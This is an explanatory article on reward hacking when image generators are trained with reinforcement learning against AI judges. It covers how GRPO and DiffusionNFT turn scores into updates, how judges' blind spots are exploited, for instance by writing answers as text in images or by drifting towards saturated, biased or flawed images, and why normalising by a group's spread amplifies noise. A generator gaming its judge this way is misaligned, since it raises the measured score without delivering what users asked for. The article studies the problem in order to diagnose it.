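# Reward hacking of AI image judges and the role of fine-grained scores

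## What is a generator trained on when an AI judge scores its images?

A text-to-image generator is an AI model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. It first learns from a very large collection of captioned images. Many developers now add a second stage, in which the generator produces images, another AI model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to make high-scoring images more likely. The generator being trained is called the policy, and the model that scores its images is called the judge. The reward is the number that training is designed to increase, and it is computed from the judge's output.

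Some judges are models trained to predict which of two images people prefer. Others are general vision-language models (VLMs), which are language models that also take images as input, and these judge images by following written instructions. Both kinds make mistakes, and with enough training a generator tends to learn to exploit them, so the score keeps rising while the images stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. The generator receives only one number per image from the judge, so the severity of reward hacking may depend partly on whether that number represents a yes or no, a whole-number score or a fine decimal.

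### One training step

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, give an unusually complete account of a large run. Most of them work at Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks image generators by blind votes from users. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, and a single step went like this:

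1. The training program takes 48 prompts from a pool of 10,000 that real users wrote.
2. For each prompt the policy generates 24 images, each from different random noise. These 24 images are a group.
3. The judge scores every image against its prompt.
4. The program turns the judge's output into one reward per image.
5. It compares each reward with the average of the group. The difference, rescaled, is the image's advantage: positive for images above the average, negative for images below it.
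6. It adjusts the policy so that images with positive advantages become more likely and images with negative advantages less likely.

The run repeated this sequence 150 times, for a total of 172,800 images, and no person scored any of them during training. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same sequence as the generic recipe, so Arena's version is standard.

To save time, Ban and colleagues generated the training images in 10 steps at 512 by 512 pixels, while the finished model takes 50 steps at 1024 by 1024. The judge therefore scores rougher images than the ones users will see.

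### From reward to update

How step 6 works depends on the kind of generator. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps. A flow model, the type behind most recent systems, learns a direction from noise to image and follows it. An autoregressive model builds the image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before, as a language model does with text.

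Standard reinforcement learning requires the probability that the policy would produce a given image. An autoregressive model allows an exact calculation, but Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiffusionNFT* that for a diffusion model the probability can only be approximated, which takes extra computation. Flow models have a further problem because generation is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Flow-GRPO* by adding a little randomness to every generation step, in a way that leaves the overall distribution of images unchanged. Each step then has a probability that can be computed. Only the finished image receives a reward, and every step gets the same advantage.

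The "GRPO" in that name stands for group relative policy optimization, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics. Its core is one formula:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here Rᵢ is the reward of image i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that image's group, and Aᵢ is the advantage. An image that earns 0.75 in a group with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.10 has an advantage of +0.5. GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the image's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the old one, and adjusts the policy to make the product large. A cut-off removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1 in a single update. Many set-ups also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the original model.

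GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Even in a group of 24 bad images, some score above the group's average, and GRPO reinforces those.

DiffusionNFT, the method Arena used, avoids probabilities altogether. It turns each reward into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = ½ + ½ × clip((R − μ) / Z, −1, 1)

Z is a normalising constant, and "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. The program then adds fresh noise to the finished image and trains the network on it in two opposed ways: towards reproducing the image, in proportion to the weight, and away from it, in proportion to one minus the weight. At a weight of ½ the two pulls cancel at the start of an update. With the settings of Ban and colleagues, an advantage of +0.5 gives a weight of 0.55, a gentle pull towards the image. (They divide by the standard deviation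 of the whole batch instead of the group's.)

DiffusionNFT also trains models quickly. Zheng and colleagues used it to raise a model's score from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check counts, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95.

### Five ways to get a number out of a judge

Ban and colleagues print in full a prompt from a user who wanted a round logo for a YouTube channel called MaurzTV. The user asked for an ultra-modern, sophisticated design with a space and science theme and no background. Suppose the generator produces a crisp round badge with the name spelled correctly and a ringed planet, but nothing that suggests science, and puts a starry sky behind it. This image and its scores below are invented to illustrate real scoring methods.

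The oldest kind of judge here is the learned preference model, which reads the prompt and the image and computes a single real number. In most designs, a small network on top of a larger model, often called a scalar head, computes that number. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu et al., 2023) adapts the image-and-text model BLIP and trains it on about 137,000 comparisons by paid annotators. PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak et al., 2023), has no separate head. It converts the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. It was trained on more than half a million choices by people making images for their own purposes. *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2, 2023) also starts from a CLIP model, as PickScore does, and uses 798,090 human choices. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui et al., 2025) instead uses a VLM with a small network on top and 1.17 million comparisons. Arena's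 own model uses about 5 million votes.

All of them learn from pairs, through what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(image 1 beats image 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two scores. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices people actually made. HPSv3 refines this by predicting a spread around each score, to allow for annotators who disagree. If the MaurzTV badge scores 1.3 and another image in its group scores 0.9, the formula says people would prefer the badge about 60% of the time. The score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself.

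These judges make many errors even before anyone trains against them. PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on held-out choices, where guessing gets 56.8%. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman because their human experts scored 68.0%, but the experts did not know what the original user had in mind.

A second option is to ask a VLM for a rating and read the number it writes. It might give the badge 7 out of 10. UnifiedReward, a VLM tuned to output scores directly, works this way. The number can reflect the VLM's instructions as well as the image. For example, Ban and colleagues used a VLM to evaluate their finished models. They instructed it to attach a confidence between 0.0 and 1.0 to each verdict and told it that most values should fall between 0.2 and 0.5.

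A score can also be calculated from the probabilities a VLM assigns to each possible next word before it writes one. If the VLM is asked whether the badge matches the prompt, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.31, the score is 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.31), or 0.67. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) built a judge called ArtifactReward this way in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. It is asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the share of the probability that goes to "no". A score like this is smooth and looks precise, but it measures how far the judge leans towards an answer, which need not track how good the image is.

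A checklist splits the request into yes/no questions, and the score is the fraction answered "yes". Ban and colleagues had a language model write the questions before training began, 18 per prompt on average. The MaurzTV prompt got eight: whether the image is a logo, the name is visible, the logo is round, it has space elements, it has science elements, it looks ultra-modern, it looks sophisticated, and there is no background. The badge fails the science and background questions, so it scores 6/8, or 0.75. Some questions depend on others. If the judge had decided that the image was not a logo, the questions about the logo's shape, theme and look would have counted as "no" without being asked.

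All the scores described so far are pointwise, meaning that each image is scored on its own, even by preference models that learned from pairs. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) instead show the judge two images from the same group and ask which is better. An image's reward is its group win rate, the share of the other images that it beats. If the badge beats 15 of the other 23, it gets 0.65. This method requires more work from the judge, since a group of 24 contains 276 pairs. The reward also depends on the other images in the group, so the same badge would get a lower reward in a stronger group.

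The same image has now received scores of 1.3, 7, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.65, and any of these could be the R in the formulas above. Developers often combine such scores. Arena's reward, for example, puts a preference score and checklist scores on a common scale and then adds them.

### The proxy and the aim

Developers want an image that the person who wrote the prompt would be glad to have. No program can compute that, so they train the generator on a proxy, a quantity that usually goes along with it. Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy makes results worse by the true objective. Liu and colleagues describe it for images as a reward that rises while quality or diversity declines. Here it is more useful to define reward hacking slightly more widely, as raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors without improving what the reward stands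 for. This includes cases where the images get no worse, such as when a glossier planet repeatedly raises the badge's preference score while the unwanted sky remains.

Over-optimisation, a related term, means training past the point where the images stop improving even though the reward keeps rising. Before that point, the gains can be real. When Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval's checks with a KL penalty, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, while separate measures of image quality barely changed.

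The classic measurements come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

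*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a later study of language models, found that the gain achievable by optimising against a proxy grows very slowly with the amount of preference data, as the square root of its logarithm. Arena's image results look broadly similar. A generator trained with a preference model built from about 10,000 votes beat the untrained generator in 53.7% of comparisons, according to a VLM judge. With 5.6 million votes, 560 times as many, it won 64.2%. Ban and colleagues report one random seed, so the exact shape of that curve is uncertain.

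### Three places where things go wrong

Hong and colleagues show two images that help distinguish the possible causes. The prompt asks for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. One image is clean and the other has visible structural flaws.

| Judge | Clean image | Flawed image |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, a learned preference model | 0.3293 | 0.3362 |
| Object detector | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| VLM tuned to check the match with the prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
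| ArtifactReward | 0.7549 | 0.2689 |

Three of the four judges have a blind spot here, meaning a difference in quality that a judge misses or scores the wrong way round. The detector and the prompt-matching VLM miss the flaws, and HPS scores the flawed image higher. This pair was hand-picked as an illustration, but in the full test of 202 such pairs, HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108, little better than chance. Rescaling the scores would not help, because the flawed image would still score higher.

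A score's granularity is the number of distinct values it can take. The HPS scores of the two images differ by only 0.0069. Rounded to one decimal place, both would be 0.3, which would remove HPS's mistake but would also remove a real difference of the same size. An eight-question checklist has nine possible values, a win rate in a group of 24 has 24 (barring ties), and a preference model's output is practically continuous.

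The effect of a score also depends on the training rule. GRPO divides by the spread of scores in the group, which can make a tiny gap count as much as a large one. DiffusionNFT clips extreme values, and a win rate ignores the size of the gap. The same judge, with the same blind spots, can therefore change a policy a lot under one rule and very little under another. None of these rules checks whether the judge was right. *DeepSeekMath* noted in 2024 that training methods rely completely on the reward signal, which is risky because even carefully made labels can be wrong. It gave the example of PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning steps labelled by trained annotators, in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

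## What do generators learn to do when they exploit a judge?

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) report an early case with a VLM as the judge. They trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The judge, LLaVA, wrote a short description of each image, and the reward measured how closely that description matched the prompt in meaning. The generator learned to write text in its images instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above a group of eight turtles.

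LLaVA could go by the lettering in a picture instead of what the picture showed, even when the lettering was misspelled. Researchers call exploiting this weakness a typographic attack. Black and colleagues present the case as an illustration and do not count how often it happened.

Later work found the same weakness. *Test-time scaling of diffusions with flow maps* (2025) requested an image of an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45 and used a VLM to judge whether the clock showed that time. The winning image had "4:45" written on the clock face, while the hands showed some other time. The experiment searched for images that the judge would score highly, without training a generator, so any optimiser strong enough to find the loophole could exploit it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related exploit in which generators rewarded for making the requested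 words legible may cover the image in huge lettering, because the reward doesn't measure whether the text fits the scene.

Some changes are harder to classify as exploits or harmless side effects. Black and colleagues also used LLaVA to train a generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The images came to match the prompts much better, but nearly all of them turned cartoon-like. The experiment can't distinguish between two possible explanations. LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily than photographs, which would make the change an exploit. Or perhaps most pictures of cycling dolphins in the generator's original training data were cartoons, which would make it a harmless side effect.

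### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by keeping the generator and the prompts fixed and changing the judge. They used Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained it for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the learned preference model.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
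- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to check whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training, they also tracked scores that were not part of the reward. Training on a reward mostly raised its own score and closely related ones. With HPS, the preference and aesthetic scores rose while the scores for correct objects and correct meaning fell. With the detector or ORM, the reverse happened. PickScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. The HPS run on the smaller model failed completely, with scores starting to collapse soon after step 1,200.

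Each generator's images shifted towards what its judge scored highly. HPS gives higher scores to striking colour, so its generator produced vivid, over-saturated pictures with less accurate objects. Wang and colleagues also saw oversaturation, along with darkening, in their Pref-GRPO experiments. The detector and ORM reward recognisable objects, so their generators produced simple scenes with the object in the middle, which were less varied and less realistic.

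One fault appeared under all four rewards. The images contained structural artifacts, such as tennis rackets with impossible shapes, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body that merged into a bear's head. Hong and colleagues then tested a wider set of judges on their 202 pairs of clean and flawed images:

| Judge | Clean image scores higher | Tie | Flawed image scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
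| MANIQA (technical image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA (image quality, VLM-based) | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

The judges fail here in different ways. Grounding DINO and ORM give both images the same score in most pairs. When the scores differ, the clean image scores higher about three times as often as the flawed one. Training on these judges puts little direct pressure on the generator to produce artifacts, but it also does little to prevent them as the generator changes in other ways. HPS gives the two images different scores in every pair, but it scores the clean image higher only slightly more often than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA score the flawed image higher in roughly 60% of pairs, so training on either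 could directly push a generator towards artifacts.

This helps explain why combining HPS with the detector only partly worked. The combined run was steadier and less one-sided, but the colours stayed over-saturated because HPS still drove much of the training, and the artifacts remained. In the pair with the rubber-soled shoes and the wooden chair, the detector gave both images 0.4, so adding its score to the HPS score leaves the flawed image ahead by the same amount. A second judge can correct the first only where it detects something the first one misses, and neither HPS nor the detector reliably detects a bent tennis racket.

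The damage looks smaller in the benchmark scores than in the images. WISE is a benchmark that uses GPT-4o, a VLM from 2024, to grade images for realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. On the 7-billion-parameter model, HPS training raised the aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475. With the detector added, realism was 0.570, slightly above the untrained model. On the smaller model, all four rewards raised realism, from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481. So a generator can exploit its judge and still be better than before training, particularly if it started out weak. However, GPT-4o is also a judge, and there is evidence that it is poor at spotting bad anatomy.

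### Training on preference alone

Ban and colleagues tested much stronger generators. Besides FLUX.2-dev, they used DiffusionNFT to train Ideogram-4, a flow model with 9.3 billion parameters. Ideogram-4 is particularly good at rendering text and was the top open model on Arena's leaderboard at the time.

Ban and colleagues' main measure is the win rate over the base model. The trained and untrained generators both make an image for each of 1,000 real user prompts not used in training, and a VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, picks the better image. The VLM compares each pair twice, swapping the order, and a verdict that flips with the order counts as half a win. A win rate of 0.5 means training made no overall difference. They repeated the comparison with a second VLM, GPT-5.4.

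| Generator | Preference model used as reward | Win rate, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Arena's | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| FLUX.2-dev | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena's | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| Ideogram-4 | PickScore | 0.334 | 0.403 |

On FLUX.2-dev, training on a preference model alone produced little or no improvement. The two VLMs differ on which reward did better, and Gemini's 0.507 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.480 to 0.533. On Ideogram-4, training made the model worse according to both VLMs. In Gemini's comparisons, the model trained on Arena's preference scores lost to its untrained version almost three times out of four.

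If anything, these figures make the runs look better than they were. Ban and colleagues saved each FLUX.2-dev run at five points and report the best one, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. Post-training had damaged Ideogram-4's text rendering so much that every run in the table's lower half included an extra reward for spelling the requested words correctly, so those runs were not trained on preference alone.

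It is unclear why Ideogram-4 degraded more. It may have been the better model to begin with, leaving fewer real faults for the judge to correct, so the judge's errors had a larger effect. Ban and colleagues do not test this explanation.

On FLUX.2-dev, the reward kept rising, but when Gemini compared the images only on how well they followed the prompt, both trained models lost to the untrained one, and they got worse as training continued. On aesthetics, the model trained with Arena's judge matched or beat the untrained model. A preference model combines all of an image's qualities into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. For example, if richer lighting adds 0.4 to the score and leaving out a requested object subtracts 0.3, an image with both changes scores 0.1 higher, and training reinforces it. The judge may well detect the missing object but give it too little weight.

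*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows the same trade-off in an image optimised for the judge HPSv3. The image broke specific requirements in the prompt but still scored highly, apparently because it had attractive, human-centred content.

FLUX.2-dev reached the 64.2% win rate mentioned earlier only after Ban and colleagues added checklist rewards to Arena's preference score. They then examined 205 failures of this model, so they were looking at exploits that the checklists had not prevented. In one recurring pattern, the generator adds garbled text nobody requested, such as nonsense strings on a napkin. In the other, it replaces a requested style with cinematic photorealism. For instance, a prompt asking for a storybook illustration in the manner of Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph.

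They attribute both patterns to the preference part of the reward, and in a later run they used vetoes to withhold that part from images with either fault. They do not say how many of the 205 failures fell into each group. They also do not explain why meaningless lettering would raise a preference score, though the writing in the turtle case did contain the answer. The same combination of rewards produced no clear pattern of exploitation on Ideogram-4, so the method does not inevitably produce either fault.

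### Where the blind spots come from

Some blind spots arise because VLMs are bad at seeing certain attributes. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, tested VLMs on one attribute at a time. For anatomy, they rendered images of a three-dimensional human body model and asked the VLMs whether each body was anatomically correct. Half of the images had normal joint positions and half had abnormal ones, so guessing would score 50%.

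| | Anatomy | Position of objects | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluator | 78.2% | 99% | 79% |
| Best model fine-tuned for the task | 57.6% | 91.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 75.2% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 71.0% | 60.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were barely better than chance at judging anatomy. A common mistake was to call an energetic pose, such as running or kicking a ball, physically impossible. A generator trained on such a judge might learn to avoid energetic poses, though Parthasarathy and colleagues did not train one. The two VLMs date from 2024, so newer models may well do better. But fine-tuning brought a smaller model close to human accuracy on position and style and hardly helped with anatomy, which suggests that the problem is not just a lack of examples.

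Their explanation is that the part of a VLM that processes images usually learns from captions. A caption for a photograph of a footballer would mention the footballer and the ball, but not that the knee bends the right way. This is plausible, but their follow-up experiment complicates it. When they asked the VLMs to estimate the joint angles before giving a verdict, the estimates were reasonable, but accuracy stayed between 46% and 54%. This suggests that the VLMs had picked up at least some of the relevant information but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

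An overall rating can hide all this. Parthasarathy and colleagues also had more than 40 people compare pairs of generated images, both overall and on six separate attributes. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.46, close to PickScore's 0.50. Among the six attributes, GPT-4o agreed with people most about whether the requested objects were present, which was the only attribute with a weak relationship to people's overall preference. A judge can therefore score reasonably well on a standard test while missing much of what people care about, and reinforcement learning will train the generator to exploit those gaps.

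Other blind spots come from the people whose choices the judge learned from. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces. They told participants the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs removes most differences in image quality, and participants still tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher. This happened even when the instructions asked them to judge only fidelity and quality, although the effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference.

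Preference models show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces along 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, and measured which edits correlated with higher scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference models they tested, at 0.64 for PickScore, 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30, possibly because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste.

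These judges predict what people choose, so in one sense they work correctly. The error is treating those choices as a measure of image quality, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not fix that.

### Drifts that no single image shows

Anyone can spot an extra limb or garbled lettering in a single image, but Ban and colleagues found that it is often hard to tell from an image alone whether it is too photographic. Their detector therefore compares the image with the untrained model's image for the same prompt. Other changes are visible only across many images, because each image is acceptable by itself.

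*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports two examples from training against a learned reward model. The judge tended to give higher scores to images with people, and the generator began to add people to scenes that did not call for them. The generator also drifted towards anime and illustration whenever the prompt left the style open. Neither change would stand out in a single image. Late in training, PickScore, which was not part of the reward, stopped rising or fell.

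The direction of the drift depends on the judge. Ban and colleagues' generator moved towards photographs. Black and colleagues' generator moved from photographs to artistic drawings when they trained it on an aesthetic predictor, whose highest-rated training images were mostly artworks. If these judges measured the same quality, the generators would probably drift in roughly the same direction.

Drift can also change who appears in the images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited widely used image judges for demographic bias in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They kept a generator's weights fixed and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the judge's score, which shows what kind of image the judge favours.

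One test used prompts that did not mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", and starting noise that produced a person whom a classifier labelled as non-White. The classifier labelled 89.2% of these people as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% after optimisation with ImageReward, and 36.2% after optimisation with CLIP, an older model that measures how well text and image match.

A control suggests that the judges caused most of this. When the reward only increased fine detail, about 10% of the images that started with a Black person ended with one labelled White, compared with 86% with HPS. The figure for PickScore was only 8%, but when the prompts specified gender, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that another classifier flagged as sexualised or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

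Abdel Magid and colleagues then looked for a cause in the judges' scores, using sets of images that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest, even when the prompt was a negative word such as "dishonest". Scores for occupations also tended to follow US employment statistics, with men scoring higher in mostly male jobs and women in mostly female ones. This suggests that the judges partly reward whatever was typical in their training data. The error is easy to miss because typical images are often good ones too.

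*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this kind of audit. Xu changed only the lightness of the skin in 210 real photographs. Two of the four judges, PickScore and an aesthetic predictor, tended to score the original photograph above both the lighter and darker versions. The aesthetic predictor had strongly favoured darker skin on AI-generated faces, but on real ones it had almost no preference and leaned slightly towards lighter skin.

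Xu says that the study neither confirms nor refutes Abdel Magid and colleagues' findings, because apparent race involves much more than skin lightness. The study does show that results from generated faces may not carry over to photographs. This matters less for training a generator, because the judge will score only generated images. A bigger uncertainty is how far full reinforcement learning would push the same drift, since it changes the generator's weights rather than adjusting the starting noise of one image.

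Mannering and colleagues report a similar shift when generation is aligned with preference models. Faces become younger and more feminine, and the effect can override a prompt that explicitly asks for an unattractive face. Anyone who has read the prompt can see that last fault in a single image.

A more accurate judge would not necessarily prevent these drifts. A pointwise judge scores each image separately, so its scores cannot reflect that the last hundred doctors all looked alike. Comparing images within a group does not solve this either. If all 24 images for a prompt show nearly the same person, GRPO still reinforces the most polished ones, and the reward does not reflect the lack of variety.

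## How does a tiny difference in score become a strong training signal?

Under GRPO, a group of images with nearly identical scores can affect training as much as any other group. An image's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the images look nearly alike, a judge usually gives them nearly the same score, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the small differences large.

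Two groups of four images can produce the same advantages even when the score gaps in one are 100 times as wide as in the other. For example, a judge might score one group 0.861, 0.862, 0.863 and 0.866, and the other 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The best image in the first group scores 0.003 above the average, and dividing that by the standard deviation of 0.00187 gives an advantage of 1.60. The best image in the second group scores 0.3 above the average, and the standard deviation is 0.187, so its advantage is also 1.60. The other three advantages are also the same in both groups, at −1.07, −0.53 and 0.

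Wang and colleagues, who developed Pref-GRPO, call this an illusory advantage and argue that it is the underlying cause of reward hacking in this kind of training. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) repeats their diagnosis.

### Where the factor comes from

Leaving aside the cut-off and the KL penalty, GRPO begins an update by moving the policy's weights in this direction:

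g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(xᵢ)

G is the number of images in the group, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the policy generates image i, and ∇ log p(xᵢ) is the change to the weights that raises this probability fastest. Substituting the formula for the advantage gives:

g = (1/σ) × (1/G) Σ (Rᵢ − μ) ∇ log p(xᵢ)

If all the gaps between scores become 100 times smaller, the sum does too, but 1/σ becomes 100 times larger and cancels the change. In the two groups above, 1/σ is about 535 and 5.3. The squares of a group's advantages always average exactly 1, however close the scores are.

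The exception is a group in which all the scores are equal. *BV-Blend* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, proves that every advantage is then exactly zero. Rounding can make this happen. When rounded to one decimal place, the first group's scores all become 0.9, so the group gives no signal, while the second group's scores don't change.

Rounding to two decimal places, by contrast, changes the first group's scores to 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.87. The advantages are then −0.58 for three images and 1.73 for the best one, which is more than it got without rounding. The signal therefore stays at full strength as scores get coarser, until the last difference in the group disappears.

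Most programs add a small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. A typical value is 0.0001, which would lower the advantages in the first group by only about 5%.

A yes/no score limits the factor 1/σ more effectively. In a group of 24 images, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.20, which occurs when one image gets a different answer from the rest, so the factor can't exceed about 5. The judge may still give that image the wrong answer, but GRPO can't magnify a difference of 0.001, because two yes/no scores are either equal or differ by 1.

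### Narrow scores are not always noise

A small standard deviation (σ) can still reflect real differences in quality, because a preference model's scale is arbitrary and a judge's scores may compress those differences into a narrow range. Dividing by σ then restores them, and it lets developers use the same training settings for a judge that scores from 0 to 1 and one that scores from 0 to 10. The division does harm when the images are about equally good, because most of the difference between their scores is then the judge's error.

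Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus an independent error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.002. Errors then account for about 1% of the variance in scores in a group whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.02, but 94% in a group where that standard deviation is only 0.0005, and GRPO gives the two groups equal weight.

Groups with a narrow range of scores seem to be common. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which HPS-v2.1 and CLIP give images for the same prompt almost the same score. According to *CAST* (2026), PickScore's values cluster near the top of their range across images from four generators. *CAST* also compared PickScore with GenEval 2, a benchmark that checks specific requirements, and found that the two agreed on which image was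 better only slightly more than half the time. Some disagreement is expected because they measure different things, but this result is still a reason not to trust a small lead in PickScore.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) notes that small gaps between human ratings are also often random, because users rarely give exactly the same number to two images they like equally. When the study counted close ratings as ties, its model's accuracy at predicting the preferred image rose to nearly 80%. Part of that rise is automatic, since the change removes the hardest pairs.

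Random errors mostly waste training time, because they push the policy in different directions from group to group and largely cancel over many groups. A consistent error is more dangerous. If a judge gives slightly higher scores to darker images, every group of otherwise equal images pushes the policy towards darkness. In the earlier example of the rubber-soled shoes and the wooden chair, HPS scored the flawed image 0.0069 above the clean one. In a group containing only those two images, the flawed one would get an advantage of +1 and the clean one −1, just as if the gap had been 0.5. The division only amplifies errors the judge already makes.

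### The Pref-GRPO experiments

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator with 12 billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts. The eight images in each group started from the same noise, so they differed only through the randomness added during generation. Scores within a group were therefore probably more alike than in Arena's run, where each image started from its own noise.

With UnifiedReward as the judge, the score rose quickly while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. The failure was more abrupt with HPSv2. The score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, and the images became severely over-saturated.

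HPSv2's scores also varied less within each group, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why it failed sooner. Their explanation is incomplete, because after the division both judges produce advantages of the same overall size. A narrower spread would speed up the collapse only if a larger share of it came from the judge's errors. The two judges also reward different things, which alone could explain why HPSv2 failed sooner.

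Pref-GRPO replaces the pointwise score with a group win rate. The judge, UnifiedReward-Think, is a VLM that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two images. In a control, Wang and colleagues kept the original UnifiedReward scores but converted them into win rates, counting each image as beating every lower-scoring image in its group.

| Reward used in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
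|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward, raw scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores converted to win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO (pairwise judge) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench, the team's own benchmark, has 600 prompts. The VLM Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image meets the specific requirements of its prompt. On a sample of 400 checks, Gemini agreed with the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time. The same automated process produced the training prompts and the benchmark's prompts, so GenEval is the more independent test.

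Pref-GRPO has the best result in every column of the table, but these results reveal little about reward hacking. The model trained on raw UnifiedReward scores beats the untrained model on all four measures, although Wang and colleagues describe its images as darkened. Either the measures don't detect the darkening or the tested version had not drifted far. Training on HPS raised PickScore and the aesthetic score but made the images follow their prompts less closely. The main evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids these failures is the images Wang and colleagues show from different points in training, which stay close to FLUX.1-dev's original style.

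### What ranking changes

With four images and no ties or contradictions, the images beat 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the others, so their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO turns these win rates into advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Ranking therefore limits the advantage of outliers. The best image in the first example gets an advantage of 1.34 instead of 1.60, and the effect grows with the size of the group. If one of eight images scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its advantage is about 2.65 with raw scores and 1.53 with win rates. This helps if the high score comes from an exploit, but it also reduces the reward for an image that really is much better.

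Wang and colleagues give a different reason for using win rates. They argue that spreading the rewards between 0 and 1 increases their variance and makes the advantages more reliable. The larger variance can't help by itself, because GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. Every group of four with a clear ranking gets the same four advantages, whether the original gaps were 0.001 or 0.1.

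Sun and colleagues give an example of four images with CLIP scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. They warn that such small gaps may be noise, yet GRPO gives the images advantages of −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. Win rates would give the same advantages.

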